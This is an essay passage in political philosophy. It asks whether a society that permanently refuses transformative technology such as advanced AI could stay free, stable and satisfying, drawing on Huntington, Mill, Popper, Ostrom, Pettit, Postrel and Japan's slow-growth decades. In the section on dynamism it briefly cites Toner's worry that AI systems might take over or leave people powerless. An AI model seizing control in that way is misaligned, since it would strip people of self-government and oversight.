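Fukuyama (2011) explains in *Samuel Huntington's Legacy* that Huntington's argument laid the groundwork for a strategy known as the "authoritarian transition", in which a modernising dictatorship first supplies order, the rule of law and the conditions for growth, and democracy comes later. In *Huntington on Today's Global Upheaval*, Kaplan (2013) recommended Huntington's book above any newspaper commentary to readers who wanted to understand the Arab Spring. According to EBSCO, Huntington also supplied a rationale for armies that overthrew elected governments, as Brazil's did in 1964, although he was not a crude apologist for tyrants.

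Huntington wrote that people can have order without liberty but "cannot have liberty without order". Even if this is true, his sequence of order first and liberty later also assumes that rulers who have built order will allow liberty.

His theory is also about societies in rapid change. In a foreword to the 2006 edition of Huntington's book, Fukuyama notes that traditional and fully modern societies both tended to be stable, and that most instability came early in modernisation. A society that had given up transformative technology, with a steady economy and population, would have fewer new groups to bring into politics. So it would have less reason than the new states of the 1960s to postpone political freedom for the sake of order.

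### Coming first without winning every conflict

The American writer Russell Kirk, an admirer of Burke, argued in *The Tension of Order and Freedom in the University* (1983) that freedom cannot survive the loss of order. He also called the two "ends of equal importance" and thought a healthy society keeps them in tension. Conservatives often cite him for the view that order is a society's first need, but he did not rank order above freedom.

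Conservatives still argue about how liberty relates to order. The political theorist Patrick Deneen has defended the "priority of order over liberty". The historian John Pinheiro replies in *Order and the American Culture of Liberty*, published by Religion & Liberty Online, that order is the precondition but liberty is the aim. If Pinheiro is right, giving up liberty for more order than is necessary to sustain liberty defeats the purpose of order.

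Kirk added that freedom and order both depend on religious belief. This is harder to defend, since Sweden, Denmark and the Czech Republic are among the world's least religious countries and also among its freest. Kirk might have replied that they still rely on customs inherited from more religious generations, but it would take a long time to test that.

The British philosopher Bernard Williams explained more clearly how order can come first without always outweighing other values. His 2005 collection, *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, describes securing order, safety, trust and the conditions of cooperation as the "first" political question, because people can't settle, or even raise, any other until they have dealt with it. Governments have to keep dealing with it, since order can break down at any time.

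Williams argued that a government that keeps order by terrorising people has become part of the problem it was supposed to solve. He therefore held that a state must be able to justify its power to each person it rules, and that superior strength is not a justification. People's agreement does not count either if the government produced it with the same power it is trying to justify, for example by controlling everything they hear.

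A society that refused transformative technology would have to meet this demand in every generation. It could explain the dangers honestly and let people judge. But if people accepted the refusal only because officials hid what the technology could do for them, the society would fail Williams's test even if nobody complained. In a related argument, John Rawls asked that a just society be stable because its citizens accept its principles, not because they fear its police.

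### Order without a ruler

The French anarchist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon thought that order depends on freedom, and in the 1840s he called liberty the mother of order, not its daughter. He expected free people to deal with one another through contracts they had good reasons to keep, and he later proposed federations of communes and workshops to settle larger matters. He thought governments caused much of the disorder they claimed to cure, because they protected property owners' privileges. He had little chance to test these ideas. His People's Bank, meant to give workers cheap credit, closed within months in 1849 after a court sentenced him to prison for attacking the president in print.

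The economist Friedrich Hayek explained in more detail how order can arise without anyone designing it. "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945) gives the example of tin becoming scarcer. Its price rises, so manufacturers use less of it and look for substitutes, though hardly any of them know why it is scarce. No planner could give them all the right instructions, because the knowledge needed is scattered among them. Hayek thought that languages, customs and much of English common law had also grown without a designer.

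Hayek believed that markets depend on general rules about property and contracts, and he wanted governments to enforce them. He objected to order by command, in which officials direct people towards particular results. He would therefore accept that freedom depends on general rules, but not that it depends on commands. A ban on a named technology could be a general rule, but it would become more like a series of commands if officials had to keep redrawing restrictions on invention as the technology got easier to build.

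Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist, found real communities that had made their own order. One case in her *Governing the Commons* (1990) is Törbel, a Swiss village that has managed shared pastures and forests for over five hundred years. A rule from 1517 lets each household send only as many cows to the summer pasture as it can feed through the winter. The villagers vote on their rules. A local official fines anyone who sends too many cows, and the official keeps half the fine. Ostrom found that such arrangements usually last when members can change the rules, when monitors answer to the members, and when penalties start small.

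Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner also tested Hobbes's claim that agreements are worthless unless somebody enforces them. In "Covenants With and Without a Sword" (1992), groups of players shared a resource that paid the most overall if everyone limited their use. Players overused it when they could not communicate, but those who could talk agreed on limits and mostly kept to them, even with no way to punish cheats. Groups that talked and then chose their own system of fines did best. Fines without discussion did little good because players wasted so much money punishing each other.

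The cases of the villagers and the players give Proudhon some support, since their freedom to make rules helped produce order. But both groups had rules, and Törbel also had fines. Törbel is in a country with courts and police, and Ostrom thought that self-governing groups last longer if the state recognises their right to organise. The groups were also small. Villagers can see how many cows a neighbour owns, but eight billion people can't see what is on each other's computers.

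Political scientist James Scott describes order on a larger scale without a state. In *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009), he argues that peoples in the highlands of Southeast Asia avoided states for about two thousand years, and that many had moved there to escape taxes, conscription and slavery. Critics think he exaggerates how many were fugitives, and some highlanders also raided their neighbours for slaves. After 1945, states used roads, telephones and aircraft to bring most of the hills under control. The case suggests that people can live without a state for a very long time, but these people had mountains to retreat to, and a worldwide refusal of transformative technology could leave no such refuge.

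### Two ideas of freedom

Whether order competes with freedom depends partly on what freedom is. Isaiah Berlin's "Two Concepts of Liberty" (1958) defines negative liberty as the absence of interference by others, and positive liberty as being one's own master. On the negative definition, every law takes some freedom away. A law against assault may still protect far more freedom than it removes, but only by preventing worse interference. Berlin thought that someone who gives up liberty for security may be choosing wisely, but should not call the security a kind of liberty.

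Philip Pettit, an Irish philosopher, defines freedom in *Republicanism* (1997) as the absence of domination. One person dominates another if he has the power to interfere in the other's choices without having to answer for it, whether or not he uses that power. Pettit's standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master never interferes, but the slave still has to keep him in a good mood. But a law that citizens can contest and change can interfere with them without dominating them.

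| Arrangement | Negative liberty | Freedom from domination |
|---|---|---|
| An absolute ruler who rarely interferes | People have a lot of it | People lack it |
| Strict laws that citizens control | People lose whatever the laws forbid | People have it |
| No government, and some neighbours much stronger than others | People have it until a neighbour interferes | Weaker people lack it |

On Pettit's definition, the conceptual claim is true only of order that people control. Unaccountable order is the opposite of freedom under this definition, so a government can't defend it as necessary for freedom. On Berlin's definition, the conceptual claim is false because a law can protect negative liberty but is not part of it. This leaves only the causal claim.

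The difference would matter a great deal under worldwide monitoring. Suppose inspectors watched everyone but stopped only one person in a million each year, or about 8,000 people. The loss of negative liberty might be fairly small. But if nobody could hold the inspectors to account, all eight billion people would live under domination, including those the inspectors never stopped.

Pettit's definition has difficulty with fair punishment. A fair court that sends a thief to prison does not dominate him, yet he has lost freedom in the ordinary sense. Pettit answers that the law has limited the thief's choices, much as a natural obstacle would, without subjecting him to another person's will. That distinction is real, but the thief is still confined, so a society that wants its members to be free should probably care both about how much it forbids and about who controls the people who make the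 rules.

### What history shows about the sequence

There is good evidence for a modest version of the causal claim that freedom depends on order. When governments collapse, armed groups usually restrict people's lives far more than ordinary laws did, as happened in Somalia after 1991 and Libya after 2011. But a bad enough state can be worse than none. Peter Leeson's "Better Off Stateless" (2007) compared Somalia before and after its dictatorship fell and found that most measures of living standards had improved. Foreign aid and money from Somalis abroad account for some of the improvement, but the result fits Locke's warning that an absolute ruler can be more dangerous than no government better than it fits Hobbes's view that almost any government is preferable to none.

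In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that order does not have to come before liberty. They think liberty needs both a state strong enough to enforce laws and a society strong enough to control the state. Where the state is very weak, customs may keep strongmen from taking over, but they also form a "cage of norms" that dictates much of what people may do. Where the state is far stronger than society, as in China, it can ignore what people want. Liberty grows in the narrow corridor between these conditions, where state and society strengthen each other by competing. They argue that Western Europe entered the corridor by combining Roman administration and law with the popular assemblies of Germanic tribes.

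If they are right, a state that becomes powerful before its citizens can check it has moved further from liberty. Citizens also have to keep up the contest, because a country can leave the corridor. A free society could therefore be resilient in Holling's sense but could hardly be constant. A weakness of the theory is that a society's strength is hard to measure independently, so researchers may place countries in the corridor simply because those countries turned out free.

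The record of authoritarian governments tests Huntington's sequence more directly. In his foreword, Fukuyama names Park Chung-hee, Chiang Ching-kuo, Lee Kuan Yew and Suharto as leaders who fit it. The table covers their countries and China, where many Western politicians expected growth to bring political freedom.

| Country | Authoritarian period | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1961–1987 | Democracy, after mass protests |
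| Taiwan | Martial law, 1949–1987 | Democracy, with a direct presidential election in 1996 |
| Indonesia | Suharto, 1966–1998 | Democracy, after a financial crisis and riots |
| Singapore | One party in power since 1959 | Elections, but no change of governing party |
| China | Communist rule since 1949 | No competitive national elections |

South Korea and Taiwan are the best cases for the view that order comes first and freedom follows, since both grew rich under dictatorships and have been democracies for decades. But in both countries, freedom also took political pressure. South Korean troops killed well over a hundred civilians in Gwangju in 1980, and the government agreed to direct presidential elections only after huge demonstrations in 1987. In Taiwan, Chiang Ching-kuo lifted martial law himself, but an opposition movement and the United States had been pressing for change. China has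 become many times richer since the 1970s, yet in 2018 its legislature abolished the limit on presidential terms.

Success stories like South Korea's are also a selected sample. Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz compiled a record of autocracies since 1946 and reported in 2014 that more than half of those that fell gave way to another autocracy. Some countries also became democracies without a dictator first building order. India was very poor when it began holding competitive elections in the early 1950s, and it has held them since, with one interruption in the 1970s. India is a limited counterexample, though, because it began with an experienced civil service and a well-organised ruling party, and Huntington himself considered its institutions unusually strong.

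The Soviet Union is a bigger problem for Huntington. On the first page of his book, he treated it as the political equal of the United States and Britain because its government really did govern. Fukuyama calls this apparent strength something of a Potemkin village, since even many senior Communists had stopped believing that the system was legitimate. He concludes that democracy can be destabilising in the short run but can make a country more resilient in the long run. The long run matters more for a society meant to last thousands of years, so although freedom needs some order, order also lasts better when people are free enough to accept it willingly.

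South Korea and Taiwan also had advantages that a world government with a stationary economy would lack. Their fast-growing economies created large middle classes that wanted a say in government. They depended on a democratic ally, and their citizens could compare their lives with those of people in freer countries. If such a world government took unchecked power and promised to grant freedom later, its citizens would have less reason to believe it than South Koreans had in 1961.

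## Can people be free where invention is restricted?

Free countries already ban some inventions, and hardly anyone in them feels oppressed by this. A permanent ban on transformative technology would go further than ordinary law in two ways. First, most criminal law punishes people after they do harm, but to prevent a technology whose effects nobody could reverse, a society has to stop people while their work is still harmless. Second, citizens can change ordinary laws if enough of them want to. If they can repeal the ban, it may not last, and if they can't, one generation has decided for all later ones. On Pettit's definition of freedom, a law that people can't contest or change dominates them, even if its purpose is good.

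One answer is to make the ban hard, but not impossible, to repeal. Sweden normally amends its constitution by two votes of parliament with a general election in between. Such a rule would leave people in control of the ban, but the ban would last 10,000 years only if every generation could be persuaded to keep it.

### Five grades of restriction

How much freedom people lose also depends on what the government forbids. It can try to stop a technology at any of five points.

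| Grade | What a ban on advanced AI might forbid | A ban that governments have tried |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Selling or using systems above a certain capability | Chemical weapons |
| Large-scale experiments | Training runs above a limit on computation | Nuclear tests in the atmosphere |
| Research | Looking for more efficient training methods, even on a laptop | Genetics in the Soviet Union |
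| Publication | Papers and code that describe such methods | The design of the hydrogen bomb |
| Teaching | University courses in machine learning | Human evolution in Tennessee's state schools |

The usual liberal test for such bans comes from John Stuart Mill, who argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force against people only to prevent harm to others. On this view, people should be free to do things at their own risk.

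This test already applies to products. Mill thought that when a government makes something impossible to buy, it restricts the buyer's liberty, so it needs a good reason. His example was poison. If people used poison only for murder, a government would be right to ban making or selling it. But poison also has innocent uses, so he preferred warning labels and a register in which the seller recorded the buyer's name, the quantity and the stated purpose. He thought requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale would go too far.

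AI is much more like a poison with many innocent uses than one that only murderers want. But a register of buyers works for poison because one buyer can kill only a few people and the police can trace him afterwards. It would be little help against a product that could change the world permanently before anyone checked the register. A liberal can therefore accept a ban on such a product if the danger is real and milder rules would not be enough.

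Large-scale experiments are easier to justify restricting, because they expose other people to risks they have not accepted. A government that tests a bomb in the atmosphere spreads fallout over neighbouring countries, and a company that trains a machine it may be unable to control puts everyone's safety at risk.

Such a limit can become more restrictive over time, however. Since 1990, British law has forbidden researchers to keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days. For about 25 years the rule prevented almost nothing, because nobody knew how to keep an embryo alive that long. In 2016 two teams kept embryos alive for 12 to 13 days, and scientists began to press for a later limit. A cap on computation would likewise restrict more people over time if governments had to keep lowering it.

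The liberal arguments become much stronger when the restrictions reach research. Someone who works out a better training method on a laptop harms nobody, and the government stops her because of what other people might do with the result. Officials also have to predict which research will lead to the forbidden technology, but the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict future knowledge, because anyone who could would already have it (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Karl Popper*). Google researchers designed the transformer mainly for machine translation, and the chips that train today's AI were developed for video games. An official in 2000 who wanted to prevent advanced AI would probably have allowed both. A ban on research must therefore either miss a lot or cover a great deal of harmless work.

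The Soviet ban on genetics shows what can happen when officials define a ban broadly. In August 1948, with Stalin's support, the agronomist Trofim Lysenko had the Soviet academy of agricultural sciences condemn the theory of genes. Universities dismissed geneticists and dropped their courses, and genetics did not fully regain its place until the mid-1960s. Unlike that ban, which protected a false theory, a ban on AI research might rest on a true belief about danger. But the Soviet government silenced the scientists who could have shown that Lysenko was wrong, and a society that bans AI research would also lose many of the people best able to tell whether the ban was still necessary.

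### Secrets and lessons

*On Liberty* devotes a chapter to publication. Mill argued that people who silence an opinion assume they can't be mistaken. If the opinion is true, everyone loses the chance to correct an error, and if it is false, they lose the better understanding that comes from answering it. He allowed an exception for speech that directly sets off a harmful act. In his example, a newspaper may print that corn dealers starve the poor, but the state may punish someone who says it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house.

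Instructions for building a dangerous machine don't fit this exception well, because they give people an ability without urging them to use it. An American court considered this problem in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a small magazine, planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had worked out the design largely from public sources. A federal judge temporarily blocked the article, reasoning that people killed in a nuclear war could not exercise the right to publish. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed much the same information, and the article appeared that November. No nuclear war followed, but building such a bomb also takes materials that the magazine's readers didn't have.

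Restricting publication is tempting because it can be an effective way to stop research. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Republic of Science* (1962) that if scientists could not learn of one another's results, each would continue for a while with the problems already known, but these would soon run out and science would come to a standstill. A government that wanted to stop only one kind of science would have to choose which results to withhold, and many of those would also be useful for other purposes.

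A ban on teaching is even harder to defend. From 1925 to 1967, Tennessee forbade its state schools to teach human evolution, which kept many pupils ignorant of it but did not stop biologists elsewhere from studying it. An effective ban on teaching AI would have to cover much more than AI courses, because the standard method of training a neural network applies the chain rule, which students learn in introductory calculus.

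Some knowledge may be so dangerous that even these bans would be justified. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) discusses "recipes for ruin", simple and cheap instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage to humanity. Other inventions could protect people against some of these recipes, as widespread immunity protects against a disease. If no defence against a recipe were possible, the only protection might be to suppress the branches of science that led to it. Nielsen's example is a cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface, which he finds logically possible but implausible. He worries more about self-replicating machines that are easy to make. The danger of such recipes is a serious argument for keeping a few of them secret, and it also applies to poison that people use only for murder. It is a much weaker argument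 for suppressing a whole science, since most of what scientists learn on the way to a dangerous recipe has other uses.

People could keep most of their freedom under bans on certain products and large-scale experiments. They would lose an important part of it under a broad ban on research, and it is hard to call a society free if it also controls publication and teaching. As a technology becomes cheaper to develop, a society that refuses it is pushed toward stricter bans, and the treaty that Scher's group drafted already restricts research.

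### Experiments in living and arrested change

Mill also valued freedom because people are often wrong about how to live, so they need different "experiments of living" whose results everyone can see. This argument does not depend on anyone's right to be left alone. People who follow custom only because it is the custom get no practice in judging or choosing, and these abilities weaken without use. He thought life would become "a stagnant pool" without a few original people, who keep even good customs alive by asking what they are for.

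John Stuart Mill used China as a warning. He believed it had been stationary for thousands of years because it had succeeded in making everyone alike. He was wrong about the facts, since China invented printing, gunpowder and paper money during that period. His explanation of Europe's progress has held up better. He argued that Europe advanced because its many nations and classes tried different paths and failed to suppress one another. A worldwide ban on a technology would remove some of that variety, because no country could try the technology and let the others learn from the result.

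The experiments in living that John Stuart Mill defended were mostly ways of life, and a society can have plenty of those without new machines. Mill observed that the English of his day kept inventing mechanical things yet put great pressure on everyone to be alike. If invention can flourish alongside conformity, a society might also restrict some inventions without becoming conformist. People could still found new religions, families, schools, kinds of music and forms of government. The restrictions would rule out only the ways of life that need the forbidden technology, though some people might want these very much.

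Popper's attack went deeper, because he thought the wish to stop change leads to tyranny. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he argued that Plato had been frightened by the upheavals of democratic Athens and designed his ideal city to prevent any further change. Plato believed that every city decays from its perfect form, and on Popper's reading his remedy was a rigid class system under philosopher-kings, with censorship and useful lies to keep everyone in place. Popper saw a real example in Sparta, which limited contact with foreigners, trained its boys for war and lived off the work of enslaved Greeks. He understood the appeal of such societies, because an open society makes people responsible for their own choices, which many find lonely and tiring. Classicists replied that Popper had used slanted translations and missed Plato's irony, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy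 accepts that they exposed errors in his scholarship.

Popper's argument does not depend on whether he was fair to Plato. *Popper's Institutional Turn* (2017) quotes a passage from *The Poverty of Historicism* about what it would take to stop scientific and industrial progress. A government would have to close or control laboratories, then journals and conferences, then universities and schools, then books, printing and writing, and finally speech itself. These steps follow roughly the same order as the grades above. Popper was arguing against the theory that human nature alone drives progress. According to *situational logic in the poverty of historicism* (2010), he pointed out that people also tend to be forgetful, lazy and dogmatic, so progress must depend on institutions that protect it. This counts against the idea that progress is inevitable, but it also means that stopping all progress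 requires attacking the institutions that keep people free.

That is a powerful objection to total relinquishment, which would require many of the measures on Popper's list. It is weaker against a society that refuses a few technologies and argues openly about everything, including the refusal. Popper wanted governments to make small changes, watch the results and correct their mistakes, so he would have disliked a ban that nobody could lift. But later generations can still build a technology that was refused by mistake, while they cannot undo a mistaken decision to build something irreversible. A follower of Popper could reasonably support a refusal for that reason, as long as people remained free to end it.

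### Dynamism, stasis and the world state

The American writer Virginia Postrel turned this dispute into a theory of modern politics. Her book *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998) divides people by how they feel about an unknown future, a division that cuts across left and right. Dynamists welcome constant experiment and competition, even though nobody knows where it will lead. Stasists want stability and control. *Progress and Its Enemies*, an essay on the book, explains that stasists are either reactionaries, who want to return to an idealised past, or technocrats, who accept change and even growth but want experts to make it predictable. Postrel's main argument against both is that no central body can know enough to plan progress well, which applies Hayek's point about scattered knowledge to invention.

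Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, applies this to her own field in *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025). She denies that AI safety is stasist by nature but finds a stasist streak in many of its proposals. Her clearest example is Bostrom's idea of worldwide surveillance. She also criticises attempts to keep powerful AI in few hands, the assumption that the world is safer with fewer leading AI projects, and the 2023 campaign to make companies get a licence before training the most advanced models. Workshops on licensing that she co-organised that year concluded that it was not feasible at the time. All of these proposals were meant to make the arrival of advanced AI safer, so a plan to prevent its arrival for ever would be more stasist than any of them.

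Postrel does not oppose all rules, and her five principles for good ones can be used to compare bans. She says good rules should let people act on their own knowledge, apply to simple units that people can combine freely, allow lasting and enforceable commitments, protect criticism and competition, and leave room for people to make more specific rules of their own. A fixed cap on computation fits these principles fairly well because it is simple, applies equally to everyone, and lets people below it do what they like without asking. A licensing board fits them less well because people with new ideas have to justify them to officials. Scher's treaty contains both, and a cap would become more like a licensing board if officials had to keep lowering it.

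Peter Thiel, the investor who cofounded PayPal and Palantir, argued in a June 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* that constant talk of nuclear war, climate change and dangerous AI makes a world government look like the only escape. He expects such a government to be totalitarian and to hold back science in the name of peace and safety. He put this in religious terms, suggesting that the Antichrist would come to power by promising to prevent Armageddon. Russell thought lasting safety required a world government and hoped for one, whereas Thiel sees it as the greater danger.

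Fear has not led to a world state so far. In 1946, the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international authority control the most dangerous atomic work everywhere, but the Soviet Union refused. Fear of nuclear war later produced treaties and an inspection agency, but countries kept their independence, and most kept their freedoms or gained new ones. Thiel's warning is more convincing for a permanent worldwide refusal, which needs an authority able to act in every country. Such an authority would also need tools, and Douthat pointed out that Thiel has invested in AI, surveillance and military technology that the tyrant he fears might use.

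### Rules that hold still

People in free countries already obey bans on whole classes of technology. Nearly every state has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997. It requires the owners of private chemical plants to declare what they make, and international inspectors visit the plants. Danes and Canadians are no less free for this, and being unable to keep plutonium or clone themselves doesn't make them feel oppressed. A permanent ban on a technology therefore doesn't necessarily make people unfree. However, these bans all restrict things that few people want and that mostly require special materials. A ban on advanced AI would restrict something that many millions of people would like to use, and might eventually have to cover the computers they own.

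David Manheim has replied to Toner that dynamism itself needs stability. People learn to cooperate when they deal with each other repeatedly under rules they understand. If technology keeps changing what each side can gain, people can't learn which strategies work, and may not even know what game they are playing.

A standard example from game theory makes this more exact. Suppose two companies have an agreement, and each earns 3 in every year that both keep it. If one breaks it while the other keeps it, the cheat earns 5 that year, but the other never trusts it again, and from then on each earns 1. Suppose also that each year conditions might change, which would end the game. With a 90% chance of another year, keeping the agreement is worth 30 on average and breaking it is worth 14. With a 40% chance, keeping it is worth 5 and breaking it about 5.7, so both companies have a reason to cheat,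 even though all that has changed is how likely they think present conditions are to last.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that faster change always means more freedom. Postrel's own principles include lasting commitments, which are hard to make when nobody knows what conditions will be like in five years. But rules need to stay the same only long enough for people to learn them. Manheim does not want to freeze technology. He distinguishes ordinary building, such as housing and power stations, from technologies that could upend society as a whole, and he thinks a society should decide together whether to build AI smarter than people. He also rejects authoritarian control, and counts a permanent dictatorship as one way dynamism could end. His argument supports slowing a few technologies down, but not refusing them permanently.

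The strongest reply to the dynamists is that some technologies could end freedom altogether. Toner, a dynamist herself, makes this point. AI systems might take over, a few people might use them to seize power and keep it, or everyone might gradually hand over decisions until nobody was in control. She argues that an economy of machines busy inventing things would not count as dynamism if the people in it were dead or powerless. Mill made a similar point in 1859, when he imagined automatons in human form that could build houses, fight battles, try legal cases and even say prayers, and thought that exchanging people for them would be a considerable loss. He cared that people used their own judgement, and someone who lets an AI system choose her plan of life gets as little practice at this as someone who lets custom choose it.

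Refusing advanced AI protects more freedom than it removes, at least at the lower grades, if the AI would probably take control away from people. If people could keep control of it, refusing it limits their choices and protects little. Toner also warns that preventing the worst outcomes by concentrating power would not be a success. She prefers more openness from AI companies, protection for whistleblowers and independent audits, but admits she has no full solution.

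### Freedom without growth

A halt could also reduce people's freedom more gradually. If it led to a stationary economy, people might become less tolerant and less democratic even without inspectors. The Harvard economist Benjamin Friedman made the main case for this in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005). He argued that people judge their standard of living by comparing it with their own or their parents' past and with what others have. When most people are better off than before, they care less about their rank and are more willing to see others rise. When incomes stop growing, people can improve only their rank, which requires someone else to move down.

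Suppose a woman earns 25% less, relative to the average, than her parents did. If average incomes grow by 2% a year for 30 years, they rise by 81%, and she is still about 36% better off than her parents. In an economy that does not grow, she is 25% worse off and may look for somebody to blame.

Friedman supported this with the history of the United States, Britain, France and Germany. In America, hard times for farmers in the 1880s and early 1890s came with a wave of segregation laws, and long growth after the Second World War came with the civil rights movement. He thought the danger depended on whether incomes were rising, not on how high they were, so a rich country that stopped growing would not be safe. He acknowledged a great exception in the Depression of the 1930s, when Germans turned to Hitler but Americans chose the New Deal and became more generous in many ways. Because this exception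 is so large, growth can be only one influence among several.

A large survey gives some support to the psychological part of his argument. In "Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of U.S. Political Differences", Sahil Chinoy, Nathan Nunn, Sandra Sequeira and Stefanie Stantcheva (2023) surveyed about 20,400 US residents. They asked how far people believed that one group's gains come at another's expense, for example between rich and poor, ethnic groups, or trading countries, and also asked about their parents and grandparents. People from upwardly mobile families thought in less zero-sum terms. In international survey data, so did people whose countries' economies had grown faster during their first twenty years of life.

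The political effects were less simple than Friedman's theory suggests. Americans who thought in more zero-sum terms wanted tighter limits on immigration, which fits the theory, but they also gave more support to redistributing income and to affirmative action for women and racial minorities. So zero-sum thinking is not the same as intolerance, and the survey did not show that it makes people give up democracy. These correlations also can't show how people would think after many generations without growth. They might become very suspicious of each other, or they might stop expecting to be richer than their parents.

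A stationary economy could soften the problem in some ways. If everyone's pay rose by 1.5% a year with experience, a worker would earn almost twice as much at 65 as at 20. Average pay would stay the same because a beginner would replace each person who retired. People would see progress in their own lives, though not compared with their parents at the same age. Sharing income more evenly would also help. Raj Chetty and colleagues found in 2017 that about 90% of Americans born in 1940 earned more than their parents, but only about half of those born in the 1980s did. They calculated that restoring the earlier rate of growth would have raised the later figure to 62%, while sharing the actual growth as evenly as before would have raised it to 80%. With no growth, though, even a perfectly fair distribution would not let most people earn more than their parents.

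History before 1800 is not encouraging, since incomes hardly grew and few people had political rights. Most people were also very poor, so it is hard to say whether slow growth or poverty mattered more. But villagers in Törbel, Switzerland, voted on their own rules through centuries of very slow growth.

### Japan since 1990

Japan is the obvious modern test. Its economy grew by more than 4% a year in the 1980s, until share and land prices collapsed at the start of the 1990s. Since then it has grown by an average of a little under 1% a year, and average wages, adjusted for inflation, have barely risen.

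Japan has not become markedly less free or more hostile during its decades of slow growth, as it should have if Friedman were entirely right. There were some signs of trouble for about a decade, as recorded crimes rose from about 1.6 million in 1990 to 2.85 million in 2002, the year unemployment peaked at 5.4%. Recorded crimes then fell by 80%, to about 570,000 in 2021, while growth remained slow. They rose again to about 740,000 in 2024, but Japan still has one of the lowest murder rates in the world. Voters removed the dominant Liberal Democratic Party from government in 2009 and brought it back in 2012, both times peacefully. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, gave Japan 96 out of 100 in its 2025 report, against 84 for the much faster-growing United States. The number of foreign residents has more than tripled since 1990, to about 3.8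 million. There has been a backlash, and in 2025 a party with the slogan "Japanese First" won 14 seats in the upper house, but democracy has not been in danger.

So slow growth does not quickly destroy freedom in a rich country with strong institutions. But Japan's economy may not really have stagnated. Its population has aged and begun to shrink, which lowers total growth even if each worker produces more. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, Gustavo Ventura and Wen Yao calculated in 2023 that output per working-age adult grew by 31.9% in Japan between 1998 and 2019, slightly more than the 29.5% in the United States. Flat wages are closer to what Friedman had in mind, but even people whose pay stayed the same got smartphones, better medicine and about five more years of life.

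Japan could also rely on the rest of the world. Its companies sold cars and machines to growing countries and invested in them, and its people could use what foreigners invented. Young Japanese who wanted more could move abroad. Nobody would have these outlets if every economy had stopped growing. Japan also didn't restrict invention, and it remained one of the world's leading sources of new patents, so its experience isn't evidence of how much freedom people would lose from a ban itself.

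Thirty-five years is also very short compared with the future in question, and a yearly risk too small to notice in that time could still end a democracy within a thousand years. Japan's record is good evidence against the fear that people will turn on each other as soon as growth slows, but very little evidence about how they would behave several generations later.

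## Would people find such a society satisfying?

People can be free and still dislike their lives. That is dangerous in a society meant to last for thousands of years, because the officials, inspectors and voters who must keep refusing transformative technology come from the population that has to live without it.

Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, describes two ways in which people who disagree deeply can share one set of rules. In a modus vivendi, as in a treaty between rival states, each side keeps the rules only as long as breaking them would not benefit it. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both believed that a ruler should suppress heresy, so any toleration between them lasted only while neither could win. In an overlapping consensus, people accept the rules for different moral reasons. One citizen may support religious freedom because of her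 faith, and another because he values individuality. Rawls's test is whether each group would keep supporting the rules if it became strong enough to dominate the others. If so, the society is "stable for the right reasons", which Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* explains as meaning that obeying the rules is each citizen's first choice, not a second-best forced on them by other people's power.

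A worldwide refusal of transformative technology would probably begin as a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps only while it serves its interests. The United States and China, for example, might each agree to stop because they feared losing a race. But the balance of power will shift many times in 10,000 years, so a lasting refusal needs something closer to what Rawls called an overlapping consensus, which people with different worldviews support for their own moral reasons. A Christian might think that people should not build their own successors, a trade unionist might want to protect work, and a liberal might fear that machines would end self-government. People who regard ageing as the greatest evil, and AI as the most likely cure, could hardly join such a consensus. Rawls thought a society could tolerate dissenting views that remained very much in the minority, but even a small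 group might be enough to break a worldwide refusal.

Some political scientists think Rawls underrated self-interest. In their models, citizens who reason from their own interests can sustain democracy as power shifts, partly because the losers of one election can hope to win the next. This is a good reply for elections but a weaker one for transformative AI, since the first group to build it might never need anyone's cooperation again.

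### Two hopeful pictures

Mill, in *Principles of Political Economy*, gives the classic description of a good life without growth. He disliked the "trampling, crushing, elbowing" of a society where everyone is trying to get ahead. He thought the best condition was one in which nobody is poor, nobody wants to be richer, and nobody fears being pushed back by other people's ambition. He suggested limiting what anyone could inherit to enough for a modest independence, and expected that many more people than in his own day would then have leisure. He saw as much room as ever for moral and social progress, and thought people would be more likely to improve the art of living once they thought less about money. He also wanted room for solitude and wild places, and hoped that people would choose to end growth long before they had to.

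Mill's stationary state still allowed invention, so it gives weaker support than it may seem to for the idea that people would be satisfied in a society that avoids transformative technology. He also warned that a country could lose its independence if it fell far behind its neighbours, so a stationary state is much safer if every country adopts it.

The economist John Maynard Keynes imagined something similar in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He predicted that within a century the standard of living in advancing countries would be four to eight times higher. People would still want some work, but fifteen hours a week would be enough for most of them, and their lasting problem would be how to use their freedom well.

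Keynes dreaded the adjustment to leisure. He thought people trained for generations to strive might suffer a general "nervous breakdown", and saw a warning in the idle rich of his day, who had mostly failed to find a good use for their time. He expected leisure to be hardest for ordinary people who no longer had roots in the soil, in custom or in a traditional society. A society that avoided transformative technology might have an advantage, because its customs would have more time to develop.

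Incomes in Britain and the United States have risen about as much as Keynes predicted, but most full-time employees still work more than twice the fifteen hours a week he expected. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* notes that working hours stopped falling in the 1980s and that the well-off have taken most of the gains in productivity since then. Keynes offered another explanation in his own essay when he distinguished needs that people feel whatever their neighbours have, such as the need for food, from needs that they satisfy only by feeling superior to others. He thought the desire for superiority might have no limit. Building more houses cannot satisfy everyone who wants the best house in the street, because only one of them can have it.

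Both writers assumed that a society would become rich before it stopped growing. The World Bank estimated that about 800 million people were living on less than $3 a day in 2025. A worldwide stationary state that began now would therefore leave many people very poor unless the rich shared a great deal of their wealth. A society that refused only transformative AI could let poor countries catch up first.

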